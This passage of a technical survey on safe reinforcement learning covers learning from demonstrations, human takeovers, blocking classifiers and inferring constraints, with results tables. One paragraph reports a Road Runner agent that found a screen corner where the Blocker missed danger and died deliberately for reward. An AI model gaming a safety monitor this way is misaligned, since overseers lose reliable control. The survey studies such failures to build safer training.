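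On the two tasks where SIM was tested without bad examples, it did worse than with both good and bad ones. Plain cloning of good episodes earned a high return but exceeded the cost limit. A likely reason is that an episode can be good by luck. A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth produces nine good episodes, and a clone of those nine may well take the same risks.

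### Why a cost critic needs unsafe examples

If every demonstration has a cost of zero, a critic that predicts zero for every state and action fits the data perfectly. So does a critic that predicts zero for the demonstrated actions and 50 for steering off the road. The demonstrations cannot show which critic is right because no expert steered off the road, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. The policy may then choose an unfamiliar action because the critic's training data contains no example of it causing harm.

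Near misses and recoveries are more informative than demonstrations of routine safe behavior, because they show where danger begins and how to escape it. Recordings of violations are more informative still, which is why Recovery RL trains its recovery policy on them. Such examples are difficult to collect without causing the harm they record.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A supervisor can stop an action just before it does damage and still record that the agent attempted it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues applied this idea to agents learning Atari games. At each step, a person saw the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent was penalized for proposing it. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on these decisions, called the Blocker, took over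 from the person.

One event counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

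An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Correcting labelling mistakes for 20 minutes and retraining the Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20. The tests also covered only catastrophes that the right action could avert at the last moment, and blocking is little use in other cases, such as when a car is already moving too fast to stop.

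Penalties alone did not make the agents safe. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophic action in about 1.2% of episodes. The rate fell to zero only when the researchers switched off both learning and random action choice. During continued training, the probability of one particular catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, apparently because the network kept losing what it had learned about avoiding that action. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns.

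Labelling takes more time when danger is rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the supervisor needed a little over four hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. If the agent had already learned to avoid danger and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would have taken about 110 days. Warm-starting the agent with a cloned policy that makes early training safer therefore also gives the supervisor fewer mistakes to label.

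Experts can also create dangerous situations under controlled conditions. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) distinguishes takeovers that prevent imminent damage from interventions that deliberately expose the robot to rare cases. For example, the operator can start with a part slightly misaligned near its opening, where the risk is low, and demonstrate how to recover.

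### Takeovers as a cost

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the veto with an expert policy that can take over the driving. In its algorithm, EGPO, a guardian compares each of the agent's actions with the expert policy. If the expert's probability density for that action is below a threshold η, the guardian sends the expert's action to the car instead. The agent learns from its own driving and from these partial demonstrations.

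Each step under the guardian's control counts as one unit of cost. The problem is therefore a CMDP with takeovers in place of collisions:

maximise J(π) subject to expected takeovers per episode ≤ C

The experiments set C to 20. One critic predicts future reward and another predicts future takeovers. A PID controller adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. In states where the guardian took over, an extra training term raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers that of the agent's.

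Without the limit on takeovers, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road. This earned a high reward in training because the guardian always rescued it, but its success rate was 0% when it drove alone. The critic had wrongly credited the dangerous action with the guardian's later success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a more direct remedy from a robot-learning system called TORL-VLA, whose critic does not credit the policy's earlier actions with success after a takeover.

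In theory, the guardian's own errors limit how safe training can be. If the expert acts unsafely with probability at most ε in any state, the expected discounted number of failures during training is at most

ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K measures how wide a range of actions the guardian accepts. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, this is 12,000ε, compared with 100ε if the expert always drove. Guaranteeing less than one failure would take an expert that errs less than once in 12,000 steps.

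EGPO did much better than this in MetaDrive, with almost no collisions in 200,000 training steps. On new roads, without the guardian, it succeeded in 85% of episodes with an average cost of 0.56. Its expert succeeded in 86% with a cost of 1.26, and a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic succeeded in 65% with a cost of 2.21. A behaviour clone had the lowest cost, 0.13, but it drove at 15 km/h instead of 27.5 and succeeded in only 57% of episodes.

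The expert was a PPO-Lagrangian agent that had trained for a long time, and the comparison does not count its collisions during that training. A small trial with a human guardian on a single map avoids this problem. Its total training cost was 6.14 over 15,000 steps, compared with 285 and 453 for two Lagrangian methods that trained for nearly 200,000 steps each. The cost per step was roughly four to six times lower, and the rest of the difference came from learning in fewer steps.

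### Fifty minutes with a human driver

EGPO still reached a success rate of 79% with its reward set to zero, so an agent can learn much from takeovers alone. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) therefore dropped the reward in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. In their method, HACO, a person holding a steering wheel decides when to take over. The agent learns to prefer the person's actions to its own, to explore where the person allows it, and to avoid takeovers.

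People react late, so the action that coincides with a takeover may not be the one that caused it. The agent may even have started to correct its mistake. HACO therefore charges for a takeover only at its first step, and makes the charge depend on how far the agent's action a differs in direction from the person's action b:

cost = 1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The penalty is 0 if the agent and the expert steer and accelerate in the same proportions, and 2 if they do the opposite. When the penalty was fixed at 1 instead, the agent learned to stay parked at the start.

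The table compares HACO with methods that learned without a supervisor. The last two columns come from tests on new roads with nobody ready to intervene.

| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Per 1,000 steps | Violations per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, fixed penalty | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
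| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
| CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |

HACO had about one-sixtieth as many violations as the safest of the other methods, mainly because it trained for one thirty-third as many steps. Its violation rate per step was only about half as high. HACO's trained policy was no safer than the two soft actor-critic policies.

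Training took about 50 minutes, during which the person controlled the car for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps but had to watch all of them. Intervening less often but for longer stretches cut the success rate to 40% in a single run. HG-DAgger, which also lets a person take over but learns only by imitating their corrections, had 38 violations and a success rate of 4%. The human trials were small, with one driver per experiment and three runs of HACO. Drivers tended to avoid danger by slowing down, and the agent copied this caution, often giving way at junctions.

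### When the guardian is wrong

A guardian that intervenes whenever the agent acts differently from the expert will also block improvements. If a cautious expert always stays behind slow vehicles, for example, EGPO's agent can never complete an overtaking manoeuvre in training, even a safe one. With experts that succeeded only 60% or 30% of the time, EGPO had higher training costs and ended with lower returns.

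*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduces TS2C, an algorithm that estimates the value of the agent's action, assuming the expert takes control from the next step on. The expert intervenes only if its own action's estimated value is higher by more than a threshold, or if several value networks disagree so much that the situation is probably unfamiliar.

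In driving tests with strong, medium and weak experts, TS2C reached similar performance with all three, while EGPO did much worse with the medium and weak ones. TS2C also had lower training costs, and its takeover rate fell quickly. However, TS2C needs a reward function and a warm-up period in which the expert drives with random noise added to its actions, which could cause accidents on a real road.

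The safety guarantee is also weaker than a cost limit. To account for harm, TS2C subtracts w times the cost from the reward, with a fixed price w. Leaving aside a term for the takeover threshold, the bound is

J_C(training) ≤ J_C(expert) + (J(training) − J(expert))/w

so the agent may cause more harm than the expert if it earns enough extra reward. In the two-route building, let the expert always take the long route. With w = 4/30, both routes are worth about 4.67, and the guardian lets the robot take the short one every time, at a cost of 40 against a limit of 25. With w = 0.2, the long route is worth 4 and the short route 2, and the guardian can intervene. The designer still has to find the right price.

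The same comparison of values can determine how much an agent learns from an expert takeover. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the expert's action extra weight only if its estimated value is higher than that of the agent's own choice. This protects the agent from poor expert actions, but an inaccurate critic could also make it ignore good ones.

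### Who keeps watch

The supervisor's attention is often the scarcest resource. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot asks for help in states where it expects to differ most from the expert. After 5,000 steps, it matched a method in which the expert watches continuously. The expert was a PPO-Lagrangian agent, so the test did not include fatigue or delayed reactions. The experiments in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) do include human delay. There, the supervisor only has to press an emergency stop, and the agent starts from a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task.

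*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of the supervision to a second learning agent, which decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person as backup. Such systems have the same weakness as a cost critic trained on safe data, because an agent that does not recognise a danger will not ask for help with it. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that any rule allowing the supervisor to stop watching either block the action itself or ensure that a person is watching, for every new kind of catastrophe.

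## Inferring unknown constraints from demonstrations

Guided learning and takeovers need a cost function or a supervisor to identify harm, but experts often follow unwritten rules. A person clearing a table avoids breaking the plates without being told to. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that such rules are hard to formalise and easy to forget when specifying a robot's task.

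Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer unknown constraints from demonstrations. It usually assumes that the designer knows the task reward. If an expert repeatedly passes up reward, a constraint may be the reason. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applied this idea by sampling trajectories that would have done better at the task than the expert's and treating them as unsafe. The method then searched for a set of unsafe states that every sampled trajectory entered and the expert's trajectories avoided.

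### Maximum-likelihood inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They model the expert as someone who usually, but not always, picks high-reward trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory τ under a set of constraints C is

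P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) · 1_C(τ) / Z(C)

Here R(τ) is the total reward, 1_C(τ) is 1 if C allows the trajectory and 0 if it does not, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed trajectories. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product

P(D | C) = Π exp(R(τᵢ)) · 1_C(τᵢ) / Z(C)^N

If C forbids even one demonstration, this product is zero. Otherwise the numerator does not depend on C, so the most likely C is the one with the smallest Z(C). This C rules out as much high-reward behaviour as possible while allowing everything the expert did.

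Suppose the two-route building also has a detour with a reward of 2, and five demonstrations all take the long route. With nothing forbidden, the probability of the long route is e⁶/(e¹⁰ + e⁶ + e²), or about 0.018, so the probability of all five demonstrations is about two in a billion. Forbidding the short route raises the probability of all five to 0.91, and forbidding the detour as well raises it to 1.

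Forbidding something the expert did not do never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, so maximizing likelihood alone would mean forbidding everything undemonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature of the environment. They choose the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations, measured by KL divergence. In the building, forbidding the short route reduces the divergence by 4.0, and forbidding the detour by only 0.018. With the threshold of 0.1 from their main tests, the algorithm would forbid only the short route. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this preference for few constraints as a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

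Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, but the one-at-a-time method always rules out at least 63% of the probability that the best set would. On a simulated grid, the method chose more false constraints when it had few demonstrations or a low threshold. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it detected the obstacle but also marked three free squares of floor as forbidden.

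### Learning constraints without a model

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and the transition probabilities. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements by replacing the set C with a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for allowed actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The product of these outputs over all steps, ζ(τ), replaces 1_C(τ). The gradient of the average log-likelihood is then

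(average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the learner's trajectories)

The second average comes from differentiating log Z, and it requires a learner that is already optimal under the current constraints. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps:

1. **Update the policy.** PPO with a Lagrange multiplier maximises reward while keeping the cost, based on 1 − ζ, below a very small limit.
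2. **Update the constraint.** The gradient raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. The two effects cancel where both go equally often.

An extra term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

This procedure is model-free, but it is unsafe to run on a real machine because the learner has to try forbidden behaviour before comparison with the expert can rule it out. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their setting with two bridges. The shorter one has a lion on it in the real world but not in the simulator. The learner can cross that bridge harmlessly in simulation, and the constraint network learns to forbid crossing it because the expert never does.

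In tests with two simulated running robots, ICRL and a variant of GAIL both reached the expert's level of reward and safety. GAIL is an imitation method that rewards a policy when a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Anwar and colleagues then transferred the learned constraints to other robots, including one with two disabled legs. The new robots matched the expert when they used ICRL's constraints. With those from the GAIL variant, they had no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, which suggests that the variant had forbidden too much.

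### Forbidden or merely unrewarding

The expert in the building avoids the short route even though it would have earned more, which suggests a constraint. The expert also avoids the detour, but the detour would have earned less, so the expert would probably have avoided it anyway. The demonstrations are therefore almost equally consistent with a rule against the detour and with no such rule.

Even the evidence about the short route depends on the assumed reward. If the designer overlooked a slow door on that route, and it is really worth 2 rather than 10, the five demonstrations have a probability of about 0.84 without any constraint. An algorithm that uses the reward of 10 will wrongly infer one.

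Limits on average cost cause a different problem. In the original building, the best feasible policy takes the short route half the time. A method that infers absolute prohibitions cannot forbid this route, because the demonstrations include it. The learner would therefore take it every time, at an expected cost of 40, which exceeds the limit of 25.

Kim and colleagues avoid this by comparing expected totals. Their algorithm searches for the cost function that maximizes how far the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's, then retrains the learner with the expert's expected cost as the limit. If the cost function counts trips by the short route, the expert's expected cost is 0.5 per episode, so the limit correctly allows the learner to take that route at most half the time.

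The inferred cost function may still differ from the true one, because cost functions that differ only in states the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well. However, Kim and colleagues prove that if the candidates include the true cost function, a policy trained under an inferred one earns at least as much reward as the expert and incurs at most slightly more true cost. This guarantee covers the demonstrated task, but not a new task that takes the learner to other states.

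### What several tasks add

Demonstrations of several tasks can narrow down the constraint if the same rules apply to all the tasks. For example, if an expert takes the detour while doing a different task, the detour cannot be forbidden. Demonstrations from different experts can also help, but pooling them is risky if the experts follow different rules. A learner would wrongly infer from a bus driver's recordings that everyone may use the bus lane.

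Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze whose walls a four-legged robot could walk through for a penalty. They had expert demonstrations for ten tasks, each a different combination of start and goal. A constraint network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

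Identifying the true cost function exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to earn a higher reward if the constraint is removed. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is 10,000 policies. They also prove the more practical result that a learner trained on enough tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution will, on average, do almost as well as the expert, and almost as safely, on new tasks from that distribution.

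*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that inferring constraints from a given set of demonstrations may require many of them. In the building example, recording the original errand a hundred more times would add almost nothing, but one well-chosen new errand would settle the status of the detour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' multi-task approach to train barrier functions, which can serve as safety filters.

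### CERES: learning which actions to allow

Examples of failure remove much of the ambiguity. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, use positive and negative examples to learn which actions are acceptable, and leave the choice among those actions to reinforcement learning. For each state, a network outputs a few linear limits on the action a:

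G(s) a ≤ h(s)

If the policy proposes an action outside these limits, a safety layer replaces it with the closest action within them. For example, near a wall on the right, the limit on rightward movement might be 0.05, so a proposed move of (0.1, 0.02) becomes (0.05, 0.02).

A positive example should satisfy every limit, so its training loss is its largest violation. A negative example should break at least one limit, so its loss is the smallest margin by which it satisfies any of them. If a negative example satisfies two limits by margins of 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.1, and training tightens the second limit.

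In the first test, a person guided an agent through a maze 500 times, which provided 7,228 positive examples. The 15,994 negative examples were actions that would immediately cause failure and the person's own moves in reverse. The reversed moves are questionable as negative examples, because going back along a safe path is not dangerous. PPO started and finished with a higher reward when it used the learned constraints.

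The full algorithm, CERES, does not use the expert. One policy learns the task, while a second starts from states of uncertain safety and tries to avoid failure for a fixed number of steps. The action that led to the starting state becomes a positive example if the second policy succeeds and a negative one if it fails repeatedly. CERES solves an easier problem than ICRL because it receives a signal when the agent fails and only has to learn which earlier actions make failure unavoidable. But it needs an environment that can restart from chosen states, and it learns by failing many times.

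### SafeQIL: caution outside the demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, propose SafeQIL, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of states the demonstrations do not cover, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. They argue that judging whole trajectories, as Anwar and colleagues do, makes agents too cautious. If ζ is 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the product is only 0.37, and a single very unusual step can bring it close to zero, leaving the agent little reason to return to safety.

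SafeQIL builds on soft actor-critic and adds three main components.

The discriminator, φ(s), is a network that estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations rather than the agent's own experience. It keeps training as the agent learns.

**The mixed reward.** The critics learn from a blend of the task reward r and a safety penalty:

R = φ(s) r + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

With a task reward of 1, the mixed reward falls from 0.89 at φ = 0.9 to 0.15 at φ = 0.5 and −1.97 at φ = 0.1. An agent in an unfamiliar state can therefore raise its future reward by returning to familiar ones.

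**The cap on Q-values.** A large task reward could still outweigh the penalty. For each state in the agent's experience, the algorithm finds a similar demonstrated state s\*, with its recorded action a\* and the next recorded pair (s\*′, a\*′). It then computes

cap = r(s\*, a\*) + γ Q(s\*′, a\*′)

and adds (1 − φ(s)) · max(0, Q(s, a) − cap)² to the critic's loss. If Q is 12, the cap is 8 and φ is 0.25, the extra loss is 0.75 × 16, or 12. The cap is soft, so a Q-value can still exceed it.

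SafeQIL measures similarity by the angle between state vectors and ignores their length, so it treats sensor readings of (1, 2) and (2, 4) as identical. The paper's formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest similarity, presumably by mistake. The critics also train directly on the demonstrated steps, using the task reward.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A simple robot had to reach goals or circle within boundaries, and a car had to press buttons or push a box. The table gives the average reward and cost over three seeds. VICRL is a version of ICRL that estimates a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL combines GAIL with soft actor-critic. The two ICRL rows use different training settings.

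| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| Soft actor-critic, reward only | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| ICRL, first setting | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, second setting | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
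| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 93% lower than that of plain soft actor-critic, and lower than ICRL's on every task. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but the difference on Push was tiny and VICRL's rewards on the two car tasks were much worse. SafeQIL balances reward and cost better than the other methods on some tasks, but it is not consistently the safest.

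None of the methods solved the car tasks. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both. Reward in these tasks comes mainly from progress towards a goal, so a car that stayed still would have done better. SafeQIL's cost exceeded the benchmark's usual limit of 25 on all four tasks, while the human demonstrators had a cost of zero. On Button, the standard deviation of its cost across seeds was 73, larger than the mean.

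The evidence for the cap is also mixed. On Goal, removing it lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised the standard deviation from 2.7 to 14.0. With only three seeds, this weakly suggests the cap makes results more consistent, but not that it makes them safer.

### Imitation as a constraint

A year earlier, the same researchers had proposed a simpler method, SCOPIL. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise reward and randomness while keeping the policy close to the expert:

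maximise J(π) + entropy subject to KL(π_E ‖ π) ≤ δ

Here π_E is the expert's policy. Its probabilities are unknown, so SCOPIL estimates the divergence as the average of −log π(a | s) over the demonstrated steps, which is the behaviour-cloning loss. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on this loss during training.

One test of SCOPIL was a game in which the agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole while avoiding a line and a circle. SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for ICRL and 1.99 for soft actor-critic trained on reward alone, but its reward was slightly lower. ICRL did badly partly because some demonstrations passed the circle on the left and others on the right, and its policy steered between the two. On a harder board with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game. All test games began from the starting positions in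 the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about performance in unfamiliar situations.

SCOPIL applies its constraint only in demonstrated states. In other states, its agent has only the task reward and whatever its network generalises from the demonstrations. SafeQIL, by contrast, discourages its agent from staying in unfamiliar states. No published result compares the two methods on the same task. Neither produces an explicit constraint that a designer could inspect or transfer to another robot.

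### When undemonstrated does not mean unsafe

SafeQIL's discriminator measures how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations, not how dangerous it is. If an expert uses a safe route in 2% of episodes, there is a 45% chance that 40 demonstrations will omit it. If they omit it, the discriminator will penalise that route as it would a dangerous one. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that poor coverage in the demonstrations can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

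CoCoRL, a method from 2023, treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the learner to mixtures of what the experts did, so it does not need to know the experts' rewards. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. In the building, if every demonstration takes the long route, the learner can only take the long route, even when an errand requires the detour.

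A more selective rule counts undemonstrated behaviour as evidence of a constraint only if it would have earned more reward than the expert did, so the short route would count but the detour would not. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds this rule into an algorithm called CF-KKT. The algorithm learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the results. If a changed sequence has a higher predicted return than the expert's, the algorithm trains its constraint network to mark that sequence as unsafe.

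The justification is a proof by contradiction. If a changed sequence earned more reward without breaking any constraint, the expert could have done better by following it, which contradicts the assumption that the expert is optimal. Any better sequence must therefore violate a constraint. The proof does not show which step is at fault, so CF-KKT attributes the violation to the whole sequence.

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, which also learns constraints from recorded data but needs additional recordings that may include violations. On five simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, and the return rose slightly. But CF-KKT is not model-free, and its dynamics model is least reliable away from the demonstrations,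 where the changed sequences go.

Expert mistakes undermine these inferences. Scobee and Sastry's method cannot infer a rule that an expert breaks, because a single violation among 100 demonstrations makes the likelihood of that constraint zero. SafeQIL would not rule out the constraint so abruptly, but it would treat the mistake as familiar and therefore safe.

If an expert overlooks a good option, a method can infer a rule that does not exist. Suppose the building has a safe fourth route worth 8 that the expert has never discovered. It is worth more than the long route and never appears in the demonstrations, so both Scobee and Sastry's method and CF-KKT would tend to forbid it.

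Kim and colleagues tested imperfect experts by adding random noise to their actions. The algorithm did not recover the exact constraint, but the learned policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. Random noise is a relatively mild error because it varies between demonstrations. But if every driver avoids a safe road out of habit, more recordings of the same drivers will only strengthen the mistaken inference that the road is forbidden.

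## Keeping, fading or discarding demonstration data

Most constrained methods use no demonstrations, so they avoid inheriting an expert's mistakes. The four common reasons for leaving demonstrations out are each only partly convincing.

### Reasons for leaving demonstrations out

On-policy methods cannot use demonstrations in their ordinary updates because the data come from a different policy. To correct for this, the learner would have to weight each recorded action by its own probability of taking that action divided by the expert's probability, which is usually unknown. A full correction multiplies these ratios over the episode. If the expert takes each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.5, a 100-step demonstration has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, so it contributes almost nothing. But an on-policy method can add a separate imitation term to its update.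 Off-policy methods such as CVPO can store demonstrations with their own data, provided the recordings include rewards and costs.

The second reason is that the usual benchmarks supply tasks without demonstrations, so Papadopoulos and Vouros had to record their own. This has mattered less since 2023, when the DSRL benchmark began providing standard datasets for safe reinforcement learning. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses DSRL and includes as a baseline a policy cloned from only the safe trajectories, so the recordings are not all expert demonstrations. A few constrained methods assume demonstrations. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) starts with a small set of demonstrations whose steps are labelled with costs, and *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses separate demonstrations of the task, of recoveries and of failures, though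 it also learns a model of the environment.

Demonstrations also take experts' time, and experts make mistakes. The time can be modest. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar et al., 2017) used 25 demonstrations per task, and *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik et al., 2017) had a person play each Atari game between three and twelve times. Finding a skilled enough expert can be harder. People struggled to demonstrate turning a pen in virtual reality because they could not feel it, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used a trained agent as the expert. In a safety problem, using a trained agent only moves the constraint violations to that agent's own training.

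A low-scoring expert can still be useful. The person in the Atari tests was much worse at Pong and Breakout than existing algorithms, yet the agent that learned from that person's games beat the best demonstration in both. Unsafe habits are harder to remove. Chen and colleagues cloned a policy from a dataset of mixed quality, trained critics for it and then fine-tuned it with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier. The policy's cost stayed above the limit, which they attribute to unsafe actions copied from the dataset.

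Finally, imitation can cap performance. In the Atari tests, imitation alone scored below the demonstrator in every game, but adding reinforcement learning raised the score above the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games. The cap therefore applies to learners that only copy the expert or are permanently penalized for deviating from the expert.

### Where trial and error is cheap

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go without human demonstrations, entirely by playing against itself. Its predecessor AlphaGo had started from 30 million expert moves. After three days and about 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Within its first day of training, it had also overtaken a similar network trained on human games, which suggests that human data are unnecessary in Go and may even hold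 a learner back.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025, learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. However, its base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, which is a kind of demonstration data. Its answers were also hard to read and mixed languages. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a few thousand examples before reinforcement learning. These examples improved readability, which the reward for correct answers did not measure.

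A lost game or wrong answer harmed nobody when these systems trained, and a computer could score it at once. AlphaGo Zero was also given the exact rules of Go and used them to search ahead, so it was not model-free. A robot that needed 4.9 million one-minute episodes would train for more than nine years, and if one episode in a thousand ended in a collision, it would collide 4,900 times.

Simulated safety benchmarks resemble Go in this respect. A method that avoids early violations gains little on them unless researchers count those violations, which is probably another reason researchers neglect demonstrations.

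### Replaying demonstrations

After a warm start, the designer can keep the demonstrations in the replay buffer, keep a penalty for departing from the expert, fade either of these out, or discard the data.

Simply adding demonstrations to a large buffer has little effect. Suppose a buffer of one million transitions contains 10,000 from demonstrations, and each update uses a batch of 256. Uniform sampling puts an average of 2.56 demonstration transitions in each batch. Reserving half of each batch for demonstrations raises that to 128, 50 times as many. If new experience overwrites the oldest data, the demonstrations eventually disappear.

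DQfD, the algorithm of Hester and colleagues, never overwrites them. It first trains a Q-network on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. Ordinary Q-learning would fail here because it builds its targets from the highest-valued next action, and the data say nothing about actions the expert never took. DQfD therefore adds the loss

max_a [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the expert's action and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. If the expert's action has a value of 5 and another has 4.5, the loss is 4.5 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.3. Training then pushes the two values apart until the gap is at least 0.8.

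Once the agent starts to play, DQfD more often samples transitions whose value estimates have larger errors. It adds a bonus of 1 to the error for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own data, then raises the total to the power 0.4. If both have an error of 0.1, a demonstration is about 2.6 times as likely to be sampled. In the buffer above, this would put about 6.6 demonstration transitions in each batch. This share can change with the errors, and it grew during training in the hardest exploration games.

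DQfD outscored the same kind of agent trained without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games. The agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Hester and colleagues also compared DQfD with other ways of using demonstrations in two games, where only filling the buffer with demonstrations at the start worked less well than DQfD.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) drops both the pretraining and the imitation loss. Its algorithm, RLPD, starts from random weights and takes half of every batch from the recorded data and half from the agent's own experience. With 10,000 recorded transitions, each appears about once every 78 batches, so the critic could easily overfit or give far too high a value to unfamiliar actions. RLPD reduces these risks with ten critics and layer normalisation,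 which rescales a network's internal signals and so bounds its output.

RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 tasks, by a factor of 2.5 on one of them. It also worked with only 22 human demonstrations per task for a simulated hand, but made no progress with those data without layer normalisation. The exact share of old data in each batch mattered little, though training only on old data did badly. A 25% share slightly improved the final result on a walking task but slowed learning when rewards were rare. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises always taking half of each batch from old data, because this ignores how useful each transition is to the current policy.

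Another option is to reduce the share of demonstration data over time. In tests on real robots, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) started with half of each batch from old data and gradually reduced this to none. Performance improved as the robots reused data from a larger number of earlier trials. Those data came from robots that were still learning, so the result may not carry over to expert demonstrations.

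### Imitation terms that fade

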